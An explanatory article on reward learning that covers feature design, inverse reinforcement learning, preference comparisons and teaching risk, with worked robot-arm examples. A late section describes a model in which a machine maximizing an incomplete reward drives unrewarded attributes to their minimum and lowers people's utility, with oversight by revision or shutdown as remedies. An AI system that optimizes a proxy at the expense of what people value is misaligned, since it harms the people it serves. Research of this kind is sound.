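# Hand-written and learned features in reward learning

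## What a learned reward is computed from

Reward learning is a part of machine learning in which a system learns its goal from people instead of receiving it as a formula from a programmer. It builds on reinforcement learning, where an agent (a robot, a game-playing program, a language model) adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns each situation, or state, a number for how good it is. A policy determines what the agent does in each state. Given a reward function and enough computation, an agent can search for the policy that earns the most reward, so errors in the reward function tend to cause errors in behaviour.

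Rewards usually arrive over time, and researchers commonly discount later rewards when adding them up. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The value of a policy is its average discounted total across possible outcomes. For a short task, such as moving one object across a desk, researchers often add the rewards without discounting.

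### Why people learn rewards

A reward function is harder to write than it looks. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Most drivers could list these considerations, but hardly any could state how many metres of following distance are worth one lane change. Abbeel and Ng did not believe that they could either. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right.

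Showing someone how to drive is much easier than writing down a reward function for driving. A demonstration records a person doing the task as a sequence of states, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from such records. Traffic is different on every trip, so copying the driver's actions is of no use when the other cars are somewhere else. This is why IRL learns a reward, which Abbeel and Ng called "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

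Demonstrations alone never determine the reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under this reward, so it fits any demonstration despite being useless. Something else has to narrow the set of possible rewards, and much of that narrowing comes from deciding what the reward may depend on.

### A cup, a laptop and three features

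Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a desk, past a laptop. Its user cares about short movements, an upright cup and distance from the laptop. Roboticists have used versions of this scene for years. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) ran it on a real seven-joint arm in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, and Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, were still simulating it in October 2026.

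In the 2022 experiments the raw description of the scene consisted of 27 position coordinates, for the joints and the objects, together with the rotation of the robot's hand. None of these numbers is "how close the cup is to the laptop". A feature is a number of that kind: one measured aspect of a situation that a reward may depend on. Hand-written features are those that a designer names and programs before any learning starts. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues wrote two of the three that the example needs:

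- Tilt is 1 minus the vertical part of the direction in which the hand points. It is 0 for an upright cup and 1 for a cup on its side.
- Laptop closeness is max(0.3 − d, 0), where d is the horizontal distance in metres between hand and laptop. It is 0.3 directly above the laptop, 0.1 at twenty centimetres, and 0 from thirty centimetres outwards.

The third feature is the distance the hand has moved since the last step. By this point, the designer has already made many decisions. The closeness formula ignores height, so a cup just above the keyboard scores the same as one a metre above it. The formula also gives the same score at thirty-one centimetres as at three metres.

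A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the feature values in state s and w lists one weight per feature. Suppose the user's weights are −1 for movement, −2 for tilt and −3 for closeness. Path A runs straight over the laptop, with 0.8 metres of movement, no tilt, and closeness values that add up to 0.9 over the steps. Its reward is −0.8 − 2.7 = −3.5. Path B goes round the laptop, with 1.2 metres of movement, tilt values that add up to 0.1, and no closeness. Its reward is −1.2 − 0.2 = −1.4, which is higher than A's.

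The weights represent what is particular to each user. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) simulated users of a similar scene with five features. A user could want, want to avoid or ignore each feature, which gave 242 different preferences. A reward computed from these features cannot represent a sixth concern, such as the noise of the motors, because it has no weight for it.

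The representation is the whole set of quantities from which a reward is computed. It may be the three features, the raw coordinates, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers produced by a neural network. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes embeddings from feature sets. Each number in a feature set has its own definition and stands for one aspect of the task, whereas a network learns all the numbers of an embedding jointly, in the hope that they include the important aspects. The paper also holds that people judge by a representation of their own, and it traces many failures of robot learning to a mismatch between the human's representation and the robot's. The vocabulary can be used without accepting that claim about failures.

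In general, as Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues point out, the choice of features limits which rewards a machine can learn, whether it combines those features with a weighted sum or a large neural network. If the inputs describe only tilt and movement, neither method can learn a reward that depends on the laptop.

### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrating a behaviour takes skill and effort, and some people find it easier to choose between behaviours. In a preference comparison, a person judges which of two behaviours or answers is better. Learning a reward from these judgments requires a model of how choices depend on rewards, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model.

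The model supposes that each option has a positive strength p, and that a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how this becomes a statement about rewards. Write each strength as e^r, divide top and bottom by e^r(A), and the result is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is the logistic function, usually written σ, of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. In the cup example, B's reward is 2.1 higher than A's, so the predicted probability that the user chooses B is about 89%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale.

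Fitting adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and training lowers the average penalty. If the user picks B, as expected, the penalty is about 0.12; if the user picks A, it is 2.2, and training changes the weights more. Demonstrations can be fitted the same way. In the usual model, a person produces a path with probability proportional to e^reward, so a demonstration is a choice among all possible paths instead of between two.

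For a linear reward, the difference between the two paths' rewards is w · (φ(A) − φ(B)), so a feature with the same total on both paths drops out. A choice between two paths with equal tilt therefore gives no information about how much the user minds tilt. Leaving a feature out of the model does more damage. If laptop closeness is removed from the example and the other two weights are kept, the model's predicted chance that the user chooses B falls to 35%. The user still chooses B, the longer and more tilted path, and only weights that reward longer movements or more tilt can fit these choices.

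The model is a convenient approximation of people. It assumes that the judge responds to the total reward, including every feature. Merker and colleagues doubt this, and multiply each feature by an attention factor, which is zero when the person did not consider that feature in answering. In its usual form, the model also assumes one reward for everybody. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that when 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other, a system that always gives the majority's answer leaves nearly half of its users dissatisfied.

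### From written features to end-to-end learning

In the oldest arrangement, just described, a designer writes the features and the machine learns only the weights. The cup example needs three weights. Several algorithms exist for finding such weights, and Merker and colleagues still use r = w · φ, though they allow that the features may be hand-crafted, learned or suggested by a language model.

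A designer can keep the hand-written features but go beyond a weighted sum of them. A user might, for example, mind a tilted cup only near the laptop. A weighted sum of tilt and closeness cannot express this, because it penalizes tilt equally everywhere. The designer can add the product of tilt and closeness as a fourth feature, which keeps the reward linear in its features, or combine the existing features with a more flexible function. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues describe earlier methods that built logical conjunctions of simple features, or regression trees, which are branching series of tests that end in a number. All of these approaches still rely on the designer to choose the underlying features.

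A third option is to take a network already trained on other data, freeze it, and train only a small layer on its embedding. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, did this for language models' answers. They represented each answer as 2,048 numbers and trained a small network on these, with fewer than 600,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). Training it on 10,000 examples took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. A reward model built on Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma took 79 minutes on a graphics card, even with a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also freezes the language model and updates only the final layer, on the grounds that the model has already learned general representations from vast amounts of text. However, if the embedding has lost something the user cares about, the small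 layer cannot recover it.

End-to-end learning trains one network to compute the reward from raw input, so it learns the features and how to combine them at the same time. Hwang and colleagues used a four-layer network whose input was the user's instruction and a state of 19 numbers, which gave the positions and rotations of the robot's hand, the table, the laptop and the person. Someone still had to choose this "raw" input, which includes the laptop's coordinates but not the level of the coffee. Language systems usually start from a pretrained model and then update all of it. The two reward models in *CRISP* (2026) start from Alibaba's Qwen3, at 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and add an output layer with random weights. Training on comparisons then adjusts both the pretrained network and the new layer.

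### Two choices that look like one

It is tempting to put "hand-written and linear" on one side and "learned and nonlinear" on the other. Language reward models do not fit. A reward model is a trained network that outputs a reward, and for text the standard design, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) sets it out, is simple. A language model processes the prompt and the answer piece by piece, and at each piece its last hidden layer holds a list of numbers. One takes the list at the final piece, h_last, and computes

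r = w · h_last + b.

The constant b cancels in every comparison, leaving w · h_last. This reward is linear in the same sense as the cup's reward, with h_last in place of φ(s). But h_last has thousands of unnamed entries that nobody wrote by hand.

A reward is linear or nonlinear only relative to some representation. The language reward is a plain sum in its last hidden layer but a very complicated function of the words. The cup's reward is a plain sum in tilt, movement and closeness, but not in the coordinates, because closeness involves a square root and a cut-off at thirty centimetres. Knowing that a reward is "linear" is therefore very little help in judging whether a person can understand it.

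Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, train a network to produce a set of features shared by many raters, and give each rater a separate list of weights. The raters only rank pairs of answers and need not explain their criteria. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights change, which reduces the problem to logistic regression, a standard method with a single best solution. In their experiments, with simulated users, about 30 ranked examples were enough to adapt the model. Barreto and colleagues also expect the weighted sum to make each feature's contribution easier to interpret. This seems only partly right, because a reader can see how much a feature added to a score without knowing what the feature represents.

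### Coverage, data, legibility and new situations

Someone choosing among these options first needs to know whether the representation covers what the user cares about. Three hand-written features cover only three things. Raw coordinates or camera images may well contain everything the user cares about, but in a form that makes it hard to extract. An embedding has to be tested to find out what it covers.

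Learning three weights also takes far fewer human judgments than training a network with millions of parameters, and people supply judgments slowly. Hwang and colleagues observe that a single comparison provides at most one bit of information about the reward, and learning one reward function from comparisons often takes thousands of them.

A readable reward matters to anyone who has to approve the system. A user can read a weight of −3 on closeness to the laptop and dispute it before the arm moves, but can't do that when the same preference is spread over 2,048 unnamed numbers.

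The robot will meet desks that were not in its training data. If the laptop was always on the left during the demonstrations, a network trained on coordinates may have learned to prefer the right side of the desk, and would then carry the cup over a laptop placed there. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues note that a single demonstration of avoiding the laptop is equally consistent with a preference for upright cups or curved paths. The hand-written feature measures distance from the laptop's current position, but it doesn't help the robot avoid an open notebook on a new desk that the user also wants to keep dry.

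After reviewing more than a hundred papers, Bobu, Peng and colleagues concluded that a better structured representation improves performance but always requires more human effort, either to build the structure or to supervise the network that learns it. They found only a few studies that directly measured how well human and machine representations match, so they based this conclusion mostly on their reading of how each kind of method works.

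## Writing the features by hand and learning only their weights

Once a designer has written the features, learning the reward means finding a weight for each one. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identifies which rewards are consistent with an expert's behaviour.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell began with a world of finitely many states and a fully known policy. Call the expert's action in each state a₁. They proved that the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

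(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)^−1 R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of every state, I is the identity matrix, and P_a₁ and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the two actions. The expression (I − γP_a₁)^−1 R gives the value of every state if the expert keeps following the policy, and the bracket in front of it compares where the two actions lead. The formula means that the expert cannot gain in any state by departing from the policy for one step.

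The condition describes all the solutions, but far too many rewards satisfy it. The zero reward does, and so does any other constant reward, as Juneja (2020) notes in a summary of the paper. Neu and Szepesvári (2012) also point out in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* that multiplying a solution by any positive number gives another solution.

Ng and Russell chose among the solutions by adding two preferences of their own. They favoured the reward under which the expert's action beats the next best action by the widest total gap, and they subtracted a penalty for large rewards, which pushes most entries of R to zero. A standard linear programming solver can then find this reward. Neither preference comes from the demonstrations, and a person's real reward may separate good actions from bad ones only slightly, or depend on many states.

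Researchers introduced features because R can be very large. Cutting each of the robot arm's 27 position coordinates into ten intervals gives 10^27 states, each with an unknown reward. With continuous coordinates, the reward could be any function, and Juneja reports that Ng and Russell thought the general solution, which needs the calculus of variations, was algorithmically problematic. They therefore assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, another name for features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, gives the same reason for using features in large finite worlds, where they reduce the number of unknowns from one per state to one per feature.

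### Why matching the features is enough

Abbeel and Ng set themselves an easier target than the true reward. They wanted a policy that does as well as the expert's, judged by the expert's own unknown reward. Their argument starts from the value of a policy π:

value of π = E[r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + …],

where E is the average over everything that may happen. Now replace each r(s) by w · φ(s). The weights are the same at every step, so one can take them outside the average:

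value of π = w · E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …] = w · μ(π).

The list μ(π) gives the average discounted total of each feature when an agent follows policy π. These averages are called feature expectations, and they do not include the weights. A learner can estimate the expert's list, μ_E, by averaging over recorded demonstrations, and can find the list for any of its own policies by simulation.

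Two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value, whatever the weights are. A near match is also good enough. If μ(π) lies within a distance ε of μ_E, then

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for every w whose length ‖w‖ is at most 1. (The first step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.) Some limit on length is necessary, since a very large weight would turn a tiny difference in features into a large difference in value. It rules out no preferences, because dividing all the weights by the same number changes no decision. The argument does assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features; where that is only roughly so, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error.

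### The max-margin loop and a worked example

The remaining task is to find a policy whose feature expectations match. Abbeel and Ng do it in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

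In the earlier example of the cup and the laptop, suppose the cup always stays upright and there is no discounting. The two remaining features are movement and closeness, and the user's true weights for them are −1 and −3. The arm can take only three paths, and the user demonstrates the one around the laptop. The last two columns show each path's score under the weights the loop finds.

| Path | Movement | Closeness | User's reward | Round 1: (0.4, −0.9) | Round 2: (−0.6, −0.8) |
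|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 0.8 | 0.9 | −3.5 | −0.49 | −1.20 |
| Around it | 1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.48 | −0.72 |
| Wide detour | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 | 0.80 | −1.20 |

The loop starts with the path over the laptop. The user's path has 0.4 more movement and 0.9 less closeness than the arm's, so the weights that best separate the two point in the direction (0.4, −0.9). (The table doesn't rescale them, which doesn't affect the ranking.) These weights reward movement because the user's path has more of it in the only comparison so far. The best path under them is the wide detour.

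In round 2, the weights must score the user's path above both other paths. The weights (−0.6, −0.8) do this with the widest possible margin, 0.48. The best path under these weights goes around the laptop. Its features equal those of the user's path, so no margin is left and the loop stops.

The algorithm finds the right path but learns the wrong weights. Its weight on closeness is only a third larger than its weight on movement, whereas the user's is three times as large. Any ratio above about 0.44 leads to the same choice, as long as the weight on movement is negative. Abbeel and Ng note that their guarantee depends on matching the feature expectations, and that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward.

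Step 2 needs a quadratic programming solver, which the simpler projection version avoids. This version keeps a running point that starts at the first policy's feature expectations. After each new policy, it moves the running point to the point nearest μ_E on the line between the running point and the new policy's feature expectations. The new weights are μ_E minus the updated running point. In the example, the nearest point on the line between (0.8, 0.9) and (2.0, 0) is (1.488, 0.384). Subtracting it from (1.2, 0) gives (−0.288, −0.384), the same direction as before. The two versions converged at similar speeds in Abbeel and Ng's grid-world tests.

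The loop returns all the policies it has found, here all three paths. At least one of them does as well as the expert to within ε, but the mathematics does not determine which. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer look through them and pick one. The alternative is a mixture, in which the agent draws one policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen so that the average features match the expert's. Only the average has to match, so some runs may be ones the expert would never have produced.

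### Five ways to drive

For a test with a human demonstrator, Abbeel and Ng built a highway simulator. The car drove at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Its five actions were to steer to one of three lanes or leave the road on the left or right. Of the fifteen features, five recorded the car's position across the road and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane, in car lengths from −7 to +2, where 0 meant a collision.

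One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, the driver avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes further to the right. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible. In two other styles, the driver kept to the right-hand side, either leaving the road to avoid cars in the right lane or coming back onto the road to hit them. In the last style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The loop ran for 30 rounds on each demonstration, and the researchers then selected a policy by inspection.

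The learned driving resembled the demonstrations. The nice driver and its imitation both spent 60% of the time in the right lane. The driver had no collisions, and the imitation was in collision 0.01% of the time. The nasty driver was in collision 11.7% of the time and its imitation 13.3%, although the imitation spent only 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with the driver's 47%. This is good evidence that a short demonstration can select among very different behaviours when the features suit the task. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the driving, because nobody had written down a true reward to score it against. The approach later worked outside simulation. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a remote-controlled helicopter that flew advanced manoeuvres using a reward that was defined over 24 features and learned from an expert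 pilot.

### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

People are less consistent than the user in the example. If a driver takes one route on Monday and a slightly worse one on Tuesday, no single set of useful weights makes both choices optimal, so the loop has to mix policies. Usually many different mixtures match the same features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues object in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that Abbeel and Ng offer no way to choose between them.

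Their own answer is to work with probabilities of whole paths. Among all the distributions that match the demonstrated feature totals, they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. Any other choice would favour some paths for reasons that the features do not supply. Where actions have certain outcomes, the result is the exponential model of demonstrations described earlier, here with a linear reward:

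P(path) = e^(w · f(path)) / Z,

where f(path) is the path's feature totals and Z is the sum of the same exponential over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For worlds with chance outcomes Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation of this formula.

Fitting works as it does for comparisons, and the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, turns out to be very simple:

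gradient = average demonstrated feature totals − feature totals expected under the current weights.

Suppose the user of the robot arm goes around the laptop in eight runs out of ten, straight over it once, and on the wide detour once. The demonstrated averages are 1.24 for movement and 0.09 for closeness. With both weights at zero, the model gives each path a probability of one third, so the expected averages are 1.33 and 0.30. The gradient is therefore about (−0.09, −0.21), and both weights become negative. The weights settle at roughly −2.6 and −3.5, where the model assigns 80% to the path around the laptop and 10% to each of the others. The gradient is then zero because the expected features match the demonstrated ones, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about performance applies.

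A real road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected totals in two passes. For each state, the backward pass sums the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from there, and these sums give the probability of each action. The forward pass starts from the initial state and uses those probabilities to compute how often the agent visits each state.

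The researchers applied the method to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. The map had over 300,000 road segments. Each route had 22 features, which counted the miles on each type of road, at each speed level and with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. After discarding about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, the researchers trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. Given only the start and the destination, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%. Two other ways of learning weights gave 75.3% and 77.7%, so much of the gain over the fastest route did not depend on using maximum entropy.

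### Reading the weights

In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues converted the learned weights into seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. A mile of interstate counts as about 55 seconds, and each additional road segment adds 1.4 seconds, whatever its length.

Abbeel and Ng also reported the weights for their driving styles and found that they generally made intuitive sense. The table shows the weights for six of the fifteen features, rounded to three decimals.

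| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane, nice | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.108 | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

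The collision weights have the right signs, and the weight for the driver who ignored other cars is close to zero. Other weights fit the intended driving styles less well. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, but the two lanes have almost the same weight. That driver was also supposed to avoid both sides of the road, but the left side has a weight more than ten times as negative as the right, probably because the driver spent 6.6% of the two minutes on the right side and none on the left. The nasty driver on the right spent 71% of the time off the road, even though the right lane has a slightly higher weight. The explanation must be the nine distance weights missing from the table, which affect the same decisions.

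Only the differences between the weights in the lane columns are meaningful, because the car is always in exactly one of the five positions and so those five features always add up to one. Adding 0.05 to all five weights would raise the reward of every moment by 0.05 and, for drives of equal length, change no decision. But it would turn the nice driver's weight for the left side of the road from −0.044 to +0.006, which would look like a preference for driving off the road. The five weights in each row sum to zero, apart from rounding, because the algorithm computes weights by subtracting one set of feature expectations from another.

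Features that merely tend to go together cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the laptop's charger always lies beside it, and the designer adds closeness to the charger as another feature with the same values. Weights of −3 and 0, −1.5 and −1.5, or −5 and +2 then give identical rewards on every desk in the data. The data determine only the sum of the two weights, and a designer who saw the +2 alone would conclude that the user likes coffee near chargers. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires linearly independent features, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and finds that a smaller set makes the reward easier to identify. Hand-written sets can be large, however. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a cup-and-laptop task with about 95 yes-or-no features, including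 bands of distance to each object and bands of hand orientation. If exactly one band in each group applies at a time, the features in that group add up to one, just as the lanes do.

A weight's size also depends on the units of its feature. A weight of −3 per metre of closeness becomes −0.03 per centimetre, though the user's preferences are the same. Even in fixed units, the larger weight need not belong to the more important feature. The cup user's weight is −3 on closeness and −2 on tilt, but closeness never exceeds 0.3, so it lowers the reward by at most 0.9 per step, whereas a cup on its side lowers it by 2. A designer should multiply each weight by the range of its feature before comparing the results. Rescaling can also affect the learning itself. Neu and Szepesvári argue that Abbeel and Ng's method needs the correct scales of the features in advance, which they consider unrealistic.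 The method measures mismatch as ordinary distance, so a difference in a feature counts a hundred times as much in centimetres as in metres.

With maximum entropy, the overall size of the weights reflects both how much the user cares about the features and how consistently the user acts. If the user of the arm went around the laptop in 98 runs out of 100, with one run on each of the other paths, the fitted weights would be about −5.7 and −7.6 instead of −2.6 and −3.5, with the same ratio between them. The weights are larger because the user is more consistent, but someone comparing the two sets could easily conclude that the user cares twice as much about the laptop.

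Comparing a learned reward directly with the true one is a poor test. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank* (2025) recovers features together with weights. Infinitely many sets of features, each with its own weights, were equally valid, so the paper could compare its results with the truth only after converting them to a common set of features and removing differences of shift and scale. Arora and Doshi recommend measuring the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one under the true reward. This works in experiments where the researchers wrote the true reward. With a real user the true reward is unknown, and the designer can only check which weights the user's behaviour rules out.

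Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for a grid of six cells, two rows of three. The goal is the top left cell, the cell next to it is grey, and the rest are white. The weights are w₀ for white and w₁ for grey, and γ is 0.9. From the top right corner, the expert goes down and around the grey cell, through five white cells in all, instead of straight through it. For that to be optimal,

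w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀,

which simplifies to w₁ ≤ 2.539 w₀. The only other condition is that w₀ is not positive, since an agent that enjoyed white cells would put off reaching the goal. With white at −1, a grey weight of −3 and one of −300 produce exactly the same policy. The expert may find the grey cell mildly unpleasant or catastrophic, and no amount of watching on this grid will settle it. Some demonstrations reveal even less: one that Brown and Niekum show, from the same expert but a different starting cell, is also consistent with grey and white being equally bad.

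## What a missing or superfluous feature costs, and how to notice it

If the true reward is only roughly a weighted sum of the written features, the guarantee behind feature matching weakens in proportion to the largest error in that approximation, which Abbeel and Ng describe as "graceful degradation". Suppose the designer of the cup-carrying robot forgets laptop closeness, and the cup has the same movement and tilt at two moments, once directly above the laptop and once a metre away. The user's rewards for these moments differ by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. A reward computed only from movement and tilt is the same for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.45 for one of them. Two policies with matching features can then differ in reward by 0.9 at every step, or 9 over ten steps without discounting. The best and worst of the three earlier paths differ by only 2.3, so the guarantee can't exclude even the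 worst one. An omission is harmless only if the missing feature's weight times its range is small.

### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure the damage by looking at directions in the space of features. Their true reward is w* · φ(s), with w* scaled to length 1. The learner receives only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that may simply drop some of the features. A change v in the features is invisible to the learner if Av = 0. The teaching risk is

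ρ = the largest value of w* · v over all invisible v of length at most 1.

We can compute the risk ρ by splitting the true weights w* into a part p that lies within the invisible directions and a part at right angles to all of them. Only p contributes to w* · v, and the product is largest when v points along p, so ρ = ‖p‖, the length of the projection of w* onto the invisible directions. It ranges from 0, when the reward doesn't depend on those directions at all, to 1, when it depends only on them.

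Suppose the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations to within ε, as far as it can see them. Haug and colleagues prove that

|w* · μ(teacher) − w* · μ(learner)| < ε/σ + ρD.

D is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. σ is the smallest factor by which A scales a direction at right angles to the invisible ones, and it equals 1 if A only drops features. The proof separates the difference between the two lists of feature expectations into a visible and an invisible part, as with w*. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ and contributes at most its length, because w* has length 1. The invisible part is no longer than D and contributes at most ρ times its length. Better matching shrinks only the first term.

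Their example is a row of five cells with weights (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1). Each cell has one feature, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. The squared weights add up to 2.5, so dividing w* by √2.5 scales it to length 1.

| Cells the learner sees | Squared weights it misses | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | √(2.5/2.5) = 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.5 | √(1.5/2.5) ≈ 0.77 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.5 | √(0.5/2.5) ≈ 0.45 |

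### When a perfect demonstration misleads

The agent in this world starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step. The best policy heads for the right end and then alternates between cells 4 and 5, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run (before scaling). A learner that sees only cell 3 can count how often, and how early, the teacher passes through the middle. The mirror-image policy, which heads left and alternates between cells 1 and 2, earns −0.75 per step but has the same count, so the learner cannot tell the two apart.

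A worse demonstration is safer. If the teacher goes to the middle and alternates between cells 3 and 4, it earns 0.25 per step, and the only other deterministic policy with the same count earns −0.25. But to choose this demonstration, the teacher must know what the learner cannot see, and anyone who knows that would usually do better to supply the missing feature. Haug and colleagues tested an algorithm that repeatedly adds whichever available feature lowers the risk most. On grids with 100 true features, it clearly beat adding features at random and did almost as well as a much slower method that simulated the learner with every candidate feature.

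The bound is often too pessimistic. Many learners with a high teaching risk still performed well in these grids, especially with little discounting, where knowing the location of one distant reward is enough. The bound can also be too pessimistic because features are redundant. In the five-cell world, a learner that tracks four cells can work out the time spent in the fifth, yet its teaching risk is 0.32 when the missing cell is cell 4.

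The risk also depends on units. With weights of −1, −2 and −3 for the cup, leaving out closeness gives a risk of 3/√14, or about 0.80. With closeness in centimetres and a weight of −0.03, the risk drops to about 0.01. D grows to compensate, so the theorem still holds, but the risk alone would make the omission look harmless. Calculating the risk also requires the true weights. It is useful in simulations, or for asking how much an omission would matter if a user had certain preferences, but it can't be calculated from a real user's demonstrations.

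### Optimizing a reward that leaves something out

A learner that matches features at least stays close to the demonstration in the features it is given, but nothing keeps a machine that maximizes an incomplete reward close to the demonstration. Without a feature for closeness to the laptop, the robot arm carries the cup straight over the laptop because this saves 0.4 metres of movement.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this kind of trade. In the model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. The attributes share limited resources, so they cannot all rise forever, and each has a minimum value. The machine maximizes a reward that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

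If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it, use the freed resources on an attribute it is rewarded for, and score higher. The main theorem assumes that, for any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a bounded region. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this assumption, every incomplete reward eventually drives the person's utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough. The boundedness condition is also necessary, since without it the result fails for some incomplete reward.

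Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which has a utility of 16, and shifts resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two. Utility rises to 20 when all four equal 5, so anyone who stopped watching there would conclude that the reward was fine. It then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the others at zero.

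In this example the loss is modest because no attribute can fall below zero. The theorem's losses are unlimited only if attributes can get much worse. Similarly, the bound of Haug and colleagues grows with D, the range of outcomes the machine can bring about. The same omission therefore does more harm in a machine with more power over its surroundings. The result also depends on competition for resources. If avoiding the laptop took no extra movement, leaving out closeness would not push the cup towards it. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) recorded doubts about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which even a reward that depends on everything people value can still be catastrophic.

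Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider three remedies:

- The machine holds every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in its reward is then a gain for the person, but the machine has to avoid disturbing a large set of things that nobody has listed.
- The person revises the reward at regular intervals or switches the machine off. This guarantees improvement if the machine changes the world slowly and never wastes resources. The reward should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the most utility per unit of resource. In the example, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, which is the moment to stop.
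- The two methods together reach the best possible state. At each revision the reward covers only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the machine leaves the others alone.

The second and third remedies require less of the designer than specifying a complete reward, but the person still has to recognize which attributes matter most at the moment, including any that the current reward leaves out.

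### Low confidence as a warning

The perfect demonstration in the five-cell world is hard to explain with a feature for cell 3 alone. Someone who liked that cell would keep returning to it, and someone who disliked it would not cross it on the way from cell 2 to cell 4, so only a weight of zero fits the behaviour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of mismatch to test for missing features.

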